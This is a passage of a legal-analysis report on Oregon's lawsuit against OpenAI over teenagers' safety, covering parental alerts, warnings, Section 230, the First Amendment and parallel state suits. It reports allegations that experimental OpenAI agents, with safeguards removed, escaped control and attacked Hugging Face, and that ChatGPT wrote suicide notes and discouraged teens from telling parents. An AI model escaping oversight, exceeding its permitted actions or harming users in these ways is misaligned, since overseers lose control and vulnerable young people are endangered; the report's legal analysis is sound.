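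#### Clearer warnings

The state wants OpenAI to give clearer information about emotional dependence, self-harm, disordered eating and violence. An auditor could easily check whether the warnings appear, but would learn little about whether anyone understands them. A better test would be to show parents the sign-up pages and ask questions, such as whether they would always receive an alert if their child talked about suicide. The warning would have failed if many parents wrongly answered yes.

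Warnings burden users much less than identity checks do. The main risk is that people will stop reading them, as they have with cookie notices, so one clear explanation when a parent links an account would probably help more than a banner on every chat. Warnings also don't help a teenager whose parents don't know about the account, and they leave the product unchanged.

#### Parental controls and alerts that work as promised

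If a court ordered OpenAI to make alerts work "as promised", the company could comply by promising less, which would not help a child in danger. The state would do better to ask for fixed standards, such as an alert within an hour in 95% of the conversations that meet published criteria.

OpenAI's records contain the evidence needed to measure this. An auditor could take a random sample of teenagers' conversations with their names removed, have clinicians decide which ones called for an alert, and compare those decisions with the alerts OpenAI sent. The sample would have to include conversations that OpenAI's software did not flag, or the audit would miss the most important cases, those that called for an alert but were not flagged. Including them would also intrude on the privacy of teenagers who were in no danger, because someone would read their conversations.

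More sensitive alerts would also produce more false alarms. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 150 of them show signs of suicidal planning in a week, the rate OpenAI has estimated for users of all ages. If the software catches 90% of those 150 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 135 teenagers in danger and almost 1,000 who are not. OpenAI's human reviewers could remove most of the mistakes before parents heard about them, but they would have to read more teenagers' conversations. Sending alerts without that review would be faster, but parents would receive about seven false alarms for every real one and might start to ignore the alerts.

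Frequent alerts could also stop teenagers from asking for help. A teenager who knows their parents may be told about a conversation might say nothing, unlink the account or switch to another chatbot. An injunction against OpenAI would not cover the other chatbot. After Oregon sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told OPB that the company wants policies that apply to the whole industry. The risk is most serious for teenagers who are afraid of their parents, such as those whose parents abuse them or would reject them for being gay, and an alert could put them in more danger.

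There is good evidence of this effect with doctors. In 1997, Carol Ford and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 562 high school students listened to a recording of a medical appointment. When the doctor said nothing about confidentiality, 53% said they would be willing to come back. That rose to 62% when the doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions for serious danger, and to 72% when the promise had no exceptions.

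Teenagers may feel differently about a chatbot, and the students were only predicting what they would do. But the trial suggests that an exception for danger makes some teenagers less willing to talk, and that explaining the exception is better than leaving them to guess. That favours alerts with a narrow trigger that ChatGPT explains to teenagers in advance. The court could require OpenAI to track whether teenagers unlink their accounts or stop talking about their problems after an alert, because an increase in alerts would not show that more of them were getting help.

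## OpenAI's response and its possible legal defences

OpenAI has so far responded to Oregon's lawsuit only through the press, and that response may predate the suit. On the day Oregon sued, OPB reported that OpenAI had not immediately responded, and quoted a statement the company had issued after eight other states filed separate lawsuits on 14 October. The next day, Megaw wrote that spokesperson Drew Pusateri had told OPB that the company would keep working with experts and supports policies for the whole AI industry. Pusateri had made the same points in October, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI may have repeated itself, or Megaw may have mistaken the October statement for a new one.

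OpenAI's other remarks were clearly responses to the October suits. It said that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that no system is perfect (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). It also said it was reviewing "misaligned models" in reply to those states' allegations that AI agents hacked other companies (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Neither OPB nor Megaw reports a similar allegation in Oregon's complaint.

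Pusateri listed parental controls, break reminders and protections matched to a user's age, but listing them does not answer Oregon's complaint that such features often fail. He did not say how often alerts reach parents, whether OpenAI checked parental consent before August 2026, or what the company knew about harm to children while it was calling ChatGPT safe. He also did not address the allegation that ChatGPT's human-like design makes children dependent. OpenAI has separately disputed some of the safety test results. These omissions are not admissions, since companies seldom argue their evidence in press statements.

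The comparison with rivals is a weak defence to the UTPA claim, because a false statement about ChatGPT would still be false even if other chatbots were worse. It could help OpenAI against a negligence claim, because a jury can treat what other companies do as evidence of reasonable care. That evidence isn't conclusive, since a whole industry can be careless.

OpenAI's support for industry-wide rules is a policy position and gives it no defence in court. Fortune noted that Meta made a similar appeal to its competitors after its August settlement.

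### Which defences OpenAI has used so far

With no reported filing from OpenAI in Oregon, its filings in other cases are the best guide to what it will argue.

| Defence | Status | What it could do for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Raised elsewhere, against the Raine family | Defeat claims over what ChatGPT wrote |
| First Amendment | Apparently raised elsewhere, in suits over the Florida State University shooting | Defeat claims over what ChatGPT wrote, or limit what a court can order |
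| Federal limits on state AI regulation | Could raise | Defeat some state-law claims, or narrow an injunction |
| Transfer to federal court | Raised elsewhere, in Florida's suit | Change the court but leave the claims in place |

OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the university shooting. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The argument about products would matter much less in Oregon, because the UTPA covers services as well as goods and a negligence claim, unlike a product liability claim, does not require a product.

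### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person but usually can't sue Facebook. A company gets this immunity when it runs an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and the information came from "another information content provider". The Act defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state law, so it could defeat a claim under the UTPA as well as one for negligence.

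ChatGPT is plainly an online service, but OpenAI would have difficulty meeting the requirement that the information come from someone else, because its own model generates the answers.

OpenAI could argue that the model learned from other people's text and only responds to what a user types. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* describes this as the argument that chatbots "remix" information from their training data. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other people's websites, and ChatGPT sometimes does something similar. If it quotes a forum that promotes starvation diets, or translates a plan the user wrote, OpenAI can say the harmful content came from the forum or the user.

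The remix argument is much weaker when ChatGPT composes something new. The Daily Journal article contends that it should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. That reasoning fits well with the suicide notes ChatGPT wrote for a fictional 13-year-old, addressed to her family, since no website could have contained them. The state could add that a company loses its immunity if it is responsible for even part of the content.

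Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees. He told The Washington Post in 2023 that the section "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the content in dispute, according to the magazine Reason. A legislator's later opinion doesn't bind a court, but Cox's closely follows the Act's wording. Lawyers for a family suing over the Florida State University shooting have made a similar argument, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

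Reason also raises the possibility that a court could treat the chatbot itself as a separate information content provider, because its developer can't predict every answer. That would help OpenAI, but it would leave an injured person with nobody to sue. The Act defines a provider as a "person or entity", and ChatGPT is software that OpenAI runs, with no legal existence of its own.

#### Recent rulings

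A closely related recent ruling is *Bouck*, a case about AI-generated advertising on social media. The court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, according to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). Katten cautions that this was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss and does not bind other courts. OpenAI's position is arguably worse than the platform's, because an advertiser chooses to run an advert, while a ChatGPT user often does not know what the answer will be.

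A court also refused immunity to LiveRamp, a data company, for files about people that it offered for sale. The court found LiveRamp at least partly responsible for creating the files, which suggests that assembling information into something new can end the immunity. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, Goldman objects to another part of the court's reasoning, that a company loses protection by "shaping" content. If that word covered every choice about how to arrange material, most websites would be at risk.

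Some of Oregon's allegations concern ChatGPT's design more than any particular answer. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 does not block the state's claims over addictive features on TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). TikTok has a better claim to immunity than OpenAI because it mostly shows videos that other people made. If Section 230 does not block claims about TikTok's design, it should not block similar claims about ChatGPT's.

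No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own answers. The Act's wording favours Oregon, but the judge would have little direct precedent to follow.

### Why the marketing claim is safer

Most of this dispute doesn't affect a claim about OpenAI's marketing. OpenAI wrote its own help pages and announcements, so it can't attribute them to another provider, however the court classifies ChatGPT's answers.

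Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, show that the wording of a promise matters. Oregon's state courts don't have to follow these decisions but may find them persuasive.

- In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), an anonymous messaging app had promised to unmask and ban users who harassed others. The plaintiffs said it never did so. The court let their misrepresentation claims proceed, even though Section 230 blocked their claims that the app was defective.
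- In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the plaintiff had used a dating app at 15 and said that men he met there raped him. He pointed to Grindr's statement about creating a safe and secure environment. The court held that this was too general to be a promise, and that Section 230 protected it as a description of how Grindr moderated content.

OpenAI's statement that linked parents can receive safety notifications is closer to Yolo's promise, while its phrase "built with safety in mind" resembles Grindr's. This gives the state another reason to base its case on specific features. The immunity in both cases concerned messages and profiles from other users, so OpenAI would still have to show that immunity covers text generated by its own model.

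The state can also use ChatGPT's answers as evidence without asking the court to hold OpenAI liable for them. If OpenAI promised that teenagers would not receive violent roleplay, and testers received it, the roleplay would prove that the promise was false, and making that false promise would be the violation. If the state then sought the cost of treating a teenager harmed by the roleplay, it would be seeking compensation for the answer's effects, and OpenAI's defences would become relevant again. Penalties and an order to correct the marketing are therefore easier to defend than the $2.035 billion in damages.

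### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish or restrict speech. It applies to lawsuits as well as legislation, because a court order to pay damages for speech is also a government act. But it does not protect misleading commercial advertising, and it allows liability for some narrow kinds of harmful speech, such as incitement to immediate violence.

OpenAI has apparently raised a First Amendment defence in another case. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University has told a federal court that the company can't use the amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

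#### The argument for OpenAI

ChatGPT gives its users text, and readers have a right to receive information even when no human wrote it. Courts have long been reluctant to hold publishers liable for the effects of what they publish. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a teenager who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher of a mushroom guide whose errors had made two readers seriously ill. If a company were liable whenever its chatbot's words contributed to harm, it might stop the chatbot from discussing suicide, drugs or illness at all.

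#### The state's reply

A judge could treat ChatGPT as closer to a service than a publication because it writes for one person, uses what they have said before and keeps the conversation going, whereas a book gives every reader the same text. Oregon can also argue that it is challenging OpenAI's conduct, including how the company designed the chatbot, whether it sent alerts and what it told parents, which the state can do without objecting to any idea.

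The state's reply that its claims are not about speech works well for claims about alerts and age checks, but less well for claims about ChatGPT's answers. If the state has to quote ChatGPT to explain how it hurt someone, OpenAI can fairly argue that the claim is about speech.

#### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on this question came from a federal trial court in Florida on 21 May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output.

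Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots with video games and other protected media without explaining, in her view, why a language model's words are expressive. She let the product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She also let the claim under Florida's deceptive practices law continue. The law firm Quinn Emanuel treats the case as an example of plaintiffs suing over a system's design and operation rather than its publication of third-party content.

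Conway's ruling in *Garcia* left open whether chatbots have free-speech rights, though some news reports described it as deciding that they do not. She could have reached a different answer after hearing evidence about how the company designs and trains its models, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before that happened. Oregon can cite the ruling to resist an early dismissal, but it is one trial judge's preliminary view and does not bind an Oregon court.

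#### Other decisions on chatbot speech

OpenAI had won a different kind of speech case in Georgia two days earlier. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation rules and did not need to decide whether a chatbot has speech rights of its own. Quinn Emanuel reports that the court gave weight to ChatGPT's disclaimers and warnings.

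OpenAI could rely on its disclaimers in Oregon too. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes would help against a claim over one wrong answer, but very little against the claim about alerts, because parents reading it would not learn that a safety notification may never arrive.

It is unconfirmed whether the court in the university shooting cases has ruled, and no appeals court appears to have settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. An Oregon judge could avoid the question by deciding only the marketing claim. The Oregon Supreme Court has rejected a free-speech challenge to the relevant UTPA provisions in the energy drink case.

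#### Speech and the injunction

Even if Oregon wins, the First Amendment could limit the remedy. OpenAI could challenge an order requiring stronger age checks on the ground that they might keep adults and teenagers from lawful information. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, reasoning that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them and may check ages to do so. That precedent is less useful to Oregon because most of what teenagers ask ChatGPT about is unrelated to pornography.

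A federal judge in Florida was more protective of teenagers' rights when he considered a state law restricting their social media accounts. He found that young people have First Amendment rights even without their parents' consent, and that Florida had less burdensome ways to address addictive features, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*. An appeals court later let Florida enforce the law while it considered the case. Oregon's safest request would be an order requiring OpenAI to provide the protections it already advertises, since that would restrict little speech beyond what the company has offered to restrict itself.

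### Federal limits on state AI regulation

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law, such as Section 230, overrides a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. OpenAI could also argue more broadly that AI needs a single national policy, and that fifty states can't each decide how one chatbot should work.

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI, with little effect so far on a case like this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for legislation that would override many of these laws but not child safety protections. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general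 ban on state AI laws.

Even a future ban might not cover a general consumer protection law like the UTPA. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law has an AI exemption, and the Oregon Department of Justice took much the same position in its 2024 guidance. OpenAI's argument would be stronger against a detailed injunction, because an order setting error rates for age prediction looks more like AI regulation than an order to stop making a false claim does.

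OpenAI has a narrower argument under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before online services collect personal information from children under 13 and overrides inconsistent state rules. But the Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that states can still enforce rules that match COPPA's, and Oregon's reported allegations mostly concern users aged 13 to 17, whom COPPA does not cover.

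The most relevant ruling of 2026 came in Florida's suit, where a federal judge held that "complete preemption" does not apply. That doctrine covers the rare cases in which federal law governs a subject so completely that even a state-law claim counts as federal. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defence in state court.

### Moving the case to federal court

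A defendant can transfer a case from state to federal court, a step called removal, if a federal court could have heard it from the start. The defendant generally has 30 days from service to do this, the same amount of time OpenAI has to respond to Oregon's complaint.

Most cases moved from state to federal court qualify in one of two ways. Some are between citizens of different states, but this does not help OpenAI because Oregon, as a state, is not a citizen of any state. Others involve a question of federal law, which normally has to be part of the plaintiff's claim. OpenAI therefore can't move the case just by raising Section 230 or the First Amendment as a defence.

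Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 under Florida law, but one count accused the company of collecting data from children under 13 without the consent required by COPPA, a federal law. OpenAI removed the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that this count gave federal courts federal-question jurisdiction over the whole suit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

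Florida called the removal "preposterous" and asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send the case back to state court. It argued that COPPA was only one of several theories behind its consumer protection claim, and that it was not suing under the federal law. It also wanted OpenAI to pay its legal costs for the dispute, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

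Florida succeeded in having its suit against OpenAI returned to state court after about ten weeks in federal court. Mealey's reported on 10 September, in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), that the judge had ruled she had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law. On 28 September, Walker and Lotz reported in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (2026) that the state was seeking an emergency order. OpenAI's response to that request in court is unconfirmed.

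OpenAI would have an even weaker argument for removal to federal court in Oregon if the complaint relies only on the UTPA, as reports by OPB and Megaw suggest. In Florida, it could at least point to a federal statute. Among the October suits, Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting young people's data, according to Stanciuc, so the company could try the COPPA argument there. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has removed any of those cases.

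A different federal statute lets companies move a state's lawsuit to federal court if it concerns work they did for the federal government. It helped Snap, the owner of Snapchat, keep a Florida case in federal court. Bloomberg Government reports that the judge accepted jurisdiction because Snap had run public information campaigns as a federal officer. OpenAI also works for federal agencies, but it would have to connect that work to the conduct Oregon is suing over, and a contract to supply chatbots to government employees has no obvious connection to alerts for teenagers' parents.

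## How the case compares with other state lawsuits

At least ten other US states sued OpenAI between June and mid-November 2026. Most make allegations about children that resemble Oregon's, so Oregon may be able to use evidence and rulings from their cases. But the states rely on different laws, and California's suit is about a different danger.

Governments took these steps against OpenAI in 2026:

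- On 29 April, Iowa's attorney general asked for permission to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026).
- On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue.
- In June, news reports described an investigation by several states, led by New York and California.
- On 3 August, Iowa and other states demanded answers about an experimental OpenAI model that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) puts the coalition at 15 states.
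- In September, British Columbia, the Canadian province where the Tumbler Ridge shooting took place, sued.
- On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately in their own courts.
- By the morning of 17 November, California had sued over the Hugging Face attack.
- Later on 17 November, Oregon sued.

Oregon was the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety when Campbell (2026) reported on the case that evening. It is unconfirmed whether another state has sued OpenAI since.

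It is also unconfirmed whether Oregon took part in the investigation led by New York and California. Attorneys general can demand documents from a company before they sue it, and any internal records Oregon obtained that way would help it prove what OpenAI knew. Press reports on Oregon's complaint describe public evidence, such as Common Sense Media's tests and OpenAI's help pages. This weakly suggests that the state had no internal records, since a complaint can leave out confidential material.

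Taking part might not have helped much. In its own lawsuit, California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Those subpoenas concerned AI models that escaped OpenAI's control, but the company may have been more forthcoming about teenagers.

### Florida, the October suits and Oregon

Florida, the October states and Oregon all accuse OpenAI of misleading the public, but their lawsuits differ a good deal.

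| | Florida | The October suits | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Circuit court in Highlands County, after about ten weeks in federal court | A state trial court in each of the eight states | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | OpenAI; unconfirmed whether any suit names Altman | OpenAI; unconfirmed whether the suit names Altman |
| Claims | Ten counts, including deception, negligence, defective design and public nuisance | Violations of each state's consumer protection law, with additional claims in some states | Violations of the UTPA; negligence and public nuisance unconfirmed |
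| People said to be harmed | Children and adults, including victims of shootings | Children and adults, including people who received dangerous medical advice | Mainly children, and the parents OpenAI allegedly misled |
| Money | Damages, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation | Financial penalties; amounts unconfirmed | At least $2.035 billion in damages, and up to $25,000 for each wilful violation |
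| Court orders | An end to misleading claims, and parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13 | Stronger safeguards; some states also want limits on self-improving models | Stronger age checks, clearer warnings, and controls and alerts that work |

Oregon demanded a specific amount of money because its court rules required it to state one. Florida only had to say that it was seeking more than $50,000, the minimum for a case in its circuit courts. Oregon's specific demand is therefore not evidence that it has a better estimate of its losses.

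#### Florida's ten counts

Florida alleges four violations of its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. They cover unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deception, and the collection of young children's data. The other six counts are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

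Pleading so many counts protects Florida if a judge rejects some of them. For example, a judge who decided that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product could dismiss the counts for defective design and failure to warn without affecting the deception count. But more counts also give OpenAI more to attack, and Florida already lost ten weeks in federal court to the dispute over children's data.

All the counts except fraudulent misrepresentation also name Altman. Florida alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to release and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. If the state proves this, he could owe money himself. But a chief executive is not automatically liable for what a company does, and Florida also has to show that its courts have authority over a Californian. In 2024 a New Mexico judge removed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from that state's lawsuit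 but let the case against the company continue. If Oregon has left Altman out, it has avoided a dispute over whether he belongs in the case and can still question him as a witness.

Florida's deception claims also go beyond safety. The state objects that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for running farms, repairing cars and managing health care, and that Altman described one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It contrasts these statements with a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers. OpenAI can reply that Altman's description is puffery and that it warns users about mistakes. Oregon's allegation about parental alerts is easier to test than Florida's claims about how OpenAI promoted ChatGPT's abilities.

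Florida's argument that people pay for ChatGPT with "valuable consumer data" as well as money could be useful in Oregon. Florida may not need the argument, because its statute covers "providing" a service, but Oregon's ban on unconscionable tactics applies only to selling, renting or disposing of one. If an Oregon judge accepted that OpenAI trades access for data, Oregon could better answer the objection that free users never bought anything.

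Oregon and Florida define a wilful violation in nearly the same way, but Oregon's maximum penalty is two and a half times Florida's. At the maximum, 81,400 violations would produce $2.035 billion in penalties in Oregon and $814 million in Florida.

#### The eight October suits

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits contain long identical passages and share the same lawyers. The eight attorneys general therefore did not reach the same conclusion through independent investigations. The number of suits shows how many states were willing to adopt the allegations, but it is weaker evidence that the allegations are true.

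The main charge is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. Iowa says the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. Some suits also allege that ChatGPT gives poor tax advice and damages users' critical thinking.

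Iowa relies partly on private lawsuits. Its complaint cites parents who say their teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Citing their lawsuit helps show that OpenAI received a warning, but Iowa would need the chat logs and medical evidence to prove what happened to the teenager.

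Bernard and Hendrix also list several ways OpenAI allegedly created a false appearance of safety, including its nonprofit status, a broken pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the minimum ages of 12 and 13 it gave for its app. The minimum ages would be the most useful of these to Oregon, because they give parents information about the product, which a company's research budget does not.

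Several October claims have little to do with children. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some states want courts to limit models that help build their own successors. Such limits would go well beyond correcting misleading advertising, and a judge might ask how a consumer protection law gives a court the power to supervise AI research. Oregon's requests are more closely related to the harm it alleges.

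If Oregon's narrower complaint concerns only children, the state may recover nothing for adults who follow bad medical advice from ChatGPT, even though they are also consumers under the UTPA. Oregon also makes allegations about violence, but its Department of Justice refers specifically to violence by children.

#### Private lawyers

In April, Iowa asked to hire the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for a contingent fee, which would be paid out of any money the state won. The state's lawyers said the case would involve many expert witnesses and long disputes over documents. They also acknowledged that it would include claims "that have not been litigated to judgment in any court". It is unconfirmed whether this is the firm all eight states share. Florida's complaint lists lawyers from another private firm, Keller Postman.

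Contingent fees let a small attorney general's office sue a company that can afford years of litigation. They also give the private lawyers a financial reason to prefer a large payment to strong safeguards, such as better parental alerts, because their fee is a percentage of the payment. It is unconfirmed whether Oregon has hired an outside firm.

### California's case about AI agents

California sued OpenAI at almost the same time as Oregon, but over the Hugging Face attack, and the opening of its complaint contains no allegation about teenagers. Readers could easily confuse the two suits because the summary in Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) refers to deceptive safety claims, which sounds much like Oregon's case.

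California is suing OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026. The office says OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing, missed signs that the models had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

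The case could still affect Oregon's. If a California court ruled that unsafe AI testing can be a public nuisance, Oregon could cite the decision to support a nuisance claim of its own. The comparison would be imperfect, because a cyberattack can damage computer systems that the public shares, while a teenager's conversation with ChatGPT is private.

The evidence about escaped agents would be much less useful, because losing control of an experimental model has little bearing on whether OpenAI sent a parent an alert. Oregon might want to tell a jury that OpenAI also misled people about other kinds of safety, but courts generally don't let a plaintiff use past misconduct to suggest that a company probably misbehaved again.

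### Democrats and Republicans

Of the 11 state attorneys general known to have sued OpenAI, eight are Republicans and three are Democrats: Rayfield in Oregon, Kris Mayes in Arizona and Rob Bonta in California. A report from the newsletter Platformer, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), says the Republican majority in October gave the issue "a notable partisan cast" and notes that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

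The October numbers probably understate Democratic support for suing. The attorneys general of New York and California are Democrats, and states working with them on the investigation may have had good reason to wait for its results. Oregon's suit a month later is further evidence that some Democrats also want to sue.

Members of both parties have also worked together on this subject. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, lists 42 states and territories that signed an earlier letter warning AI companies about harm to children. Oregon and Florida both signed, as did five of the eight October states. But signing a letter takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a lawsuit or a particular remedy.

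The party split therefore suggests that officials in both parties regard child safety as a good reason to take on an AI company, but not that they agree about what OpenAI should do. Oregon wants better age checks and alerts, while some of the October states also want to restrict AI development. Bipartisan support also doesn't make an allegation more likely to be true, especially when officials rely on the same lawyers and few studies.

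Elections may have affected the timing of the October suits. Six of the eight states were due to elect an attorney general on 3 November, less than three weeks later, and suing an unpopular technology company can be good publicity. At the Iowa announcement, Bird quoted Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark is effective in a speech but weak evidence in court, because almost every useful product causes some harm. Rayfield, by contrast, sued two weeks after the election and does not face voters again until 2028.

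### How one state's case can affect another's

Each state's courts interpret that state's laws. If a Florida judge decided that ChatGPT's marketing was deceptive under Florida's statute, an Oregon judge would not have to reach the same conclusion under the UTPA. Even another state's supreme court can't bind an Oregon court. Only the US Supreme Court could settle a question for every state's courts, and only if the question concerned federal law.

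Other states' rulings can still persuade an Oregon court, and are likely to matter most on Section 230 and the First Amendment, because these federal laws are the same everywhere. An Oregon judge with no local precedent on chatbots would probably read a well-reasoned Iowa decision closely. Rulings that interpret a state's own statute are less useful because Oregon's law may be worded differently. The Oregon Supreme Court's decision in *Living Essentials*, for example, depended on which paragraphs of the UTPA include the word "material".

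#### Evidence

A state can use evidence from another state's case more easily than it can use the rulings. Suppose OpenAI had to give Arizona an internal report showing that half of its parental alerts failed. Oregon would then know to ask OpenAI for the same report. States can also agree to share documents, though a judge's confidentiality order may limit this. The public can usually read documents that lawyers use in an open trial.

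The first important documents may come from private cases. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four more in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The courts there have combined many of them into one proceeding, where a single judge can handle disputes over evidence. OpenAI employees will probably have to testify there, and any who later contradict that testimony in Oregon will face questions about it.

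Sharing evidence can also help OpenAI. If an expert witness for Kansas admits that a test was badly designed, OpenAI can quote the admission in every other state that relies on the test. This is a risk for Oregon because many of the public allegations come from the same research by Common Sense Media.

#### Findings that OpenAI might not be able to dispute again

Under issue preclusion, a company that has fully argued a factual question and lost may be unable to dispute it in a later case, even against a new opponent. Oregon's courts normally give another state's judgment the same effect it would have in that state, so whether Oregon could rely on an earlier finding against OpenAI would depend on where OpenAI lost. Iowa lets a new opponent rely on an earlier finding in some circumstances, while Florida generally requires both cases to have the same parties.

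Both cases would also have to raise the same question. If an Iowa court found that OpenAI's alerts did not work in September 2026, Oregon might be able to use that finding. But a ruling that OpenAI broke Iowa's consumer protection law would not establish that it broke Oregon's.

OpenAI can't use the doctrine against Oregon in the same way. If the company won in Iowa, Oregon could still present its own case, because it had no chance to do so there. A single loss is therefore a much greater risk for OpenAI than for any one state, which gives the company a reason to settle before the first trial.

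#### Conflicting orders

Several states could win injunctions with different requirements. One judge might order OpenAI to alert parents within an hour, and another might require a human reviewer to check every alert first, however long that takes. OpenAI could run a different version of ChatGPT in each state, but it would have to work out where each user lives and account for families who travel between states. Following the strictest rule everywhere or negotiating a single set of rules with all the states would be simpler.

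Teenagers in Oregon could benefit from a case in Nebraska. If they did, Oregon would have less need for an injunction, but it could still seek penalties for earlier violations.

#### Joint settlements

A company facing many similar suits usually prefers to settle them together, because paying one state does not stop the others. States that join a group settlement give up the chance of a larger award in their own courts for faster, more certain payment. Oregon could refuse a joint offer and continue alone, because its case does not depend on the others.

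OpenAI's ability to pay could become an issue if many states win. Oregon is asking for about $470 per resident, and if every state won that much per resident, the total would be about $160 billion. The Florida complaint puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, but that is investors' estimate of the company's worth, not money it can spend. The blog post *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) raises the possibility of bankruptcy, which is speculative because no court has yet awarded any state money. If OpenAI did go bankrupt, Oregon could usually continue its lawsuit but would have to compete with other creditors to collect.

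### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the maker of Character.AI, the companion chatbot service in the *Garcia* case. The state alleged that the company had endangered children and misled the public about safety, and it relied partly on Kentucky's consumer protection law. The suit, filed five months before Florida sued OpenAI, was an early test of whether a state could use such a law against a chatbot company.

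The technology in Kentucky's case is much closer to ChatGPT than Instagram is. In both Kentucky's case and Oregon's, a language model writes the messages that allegedly harm children, so the company can't simply blame another user. A ruling for Kentucky on Section 230 or free speech would apply to OpenAI with few changes.

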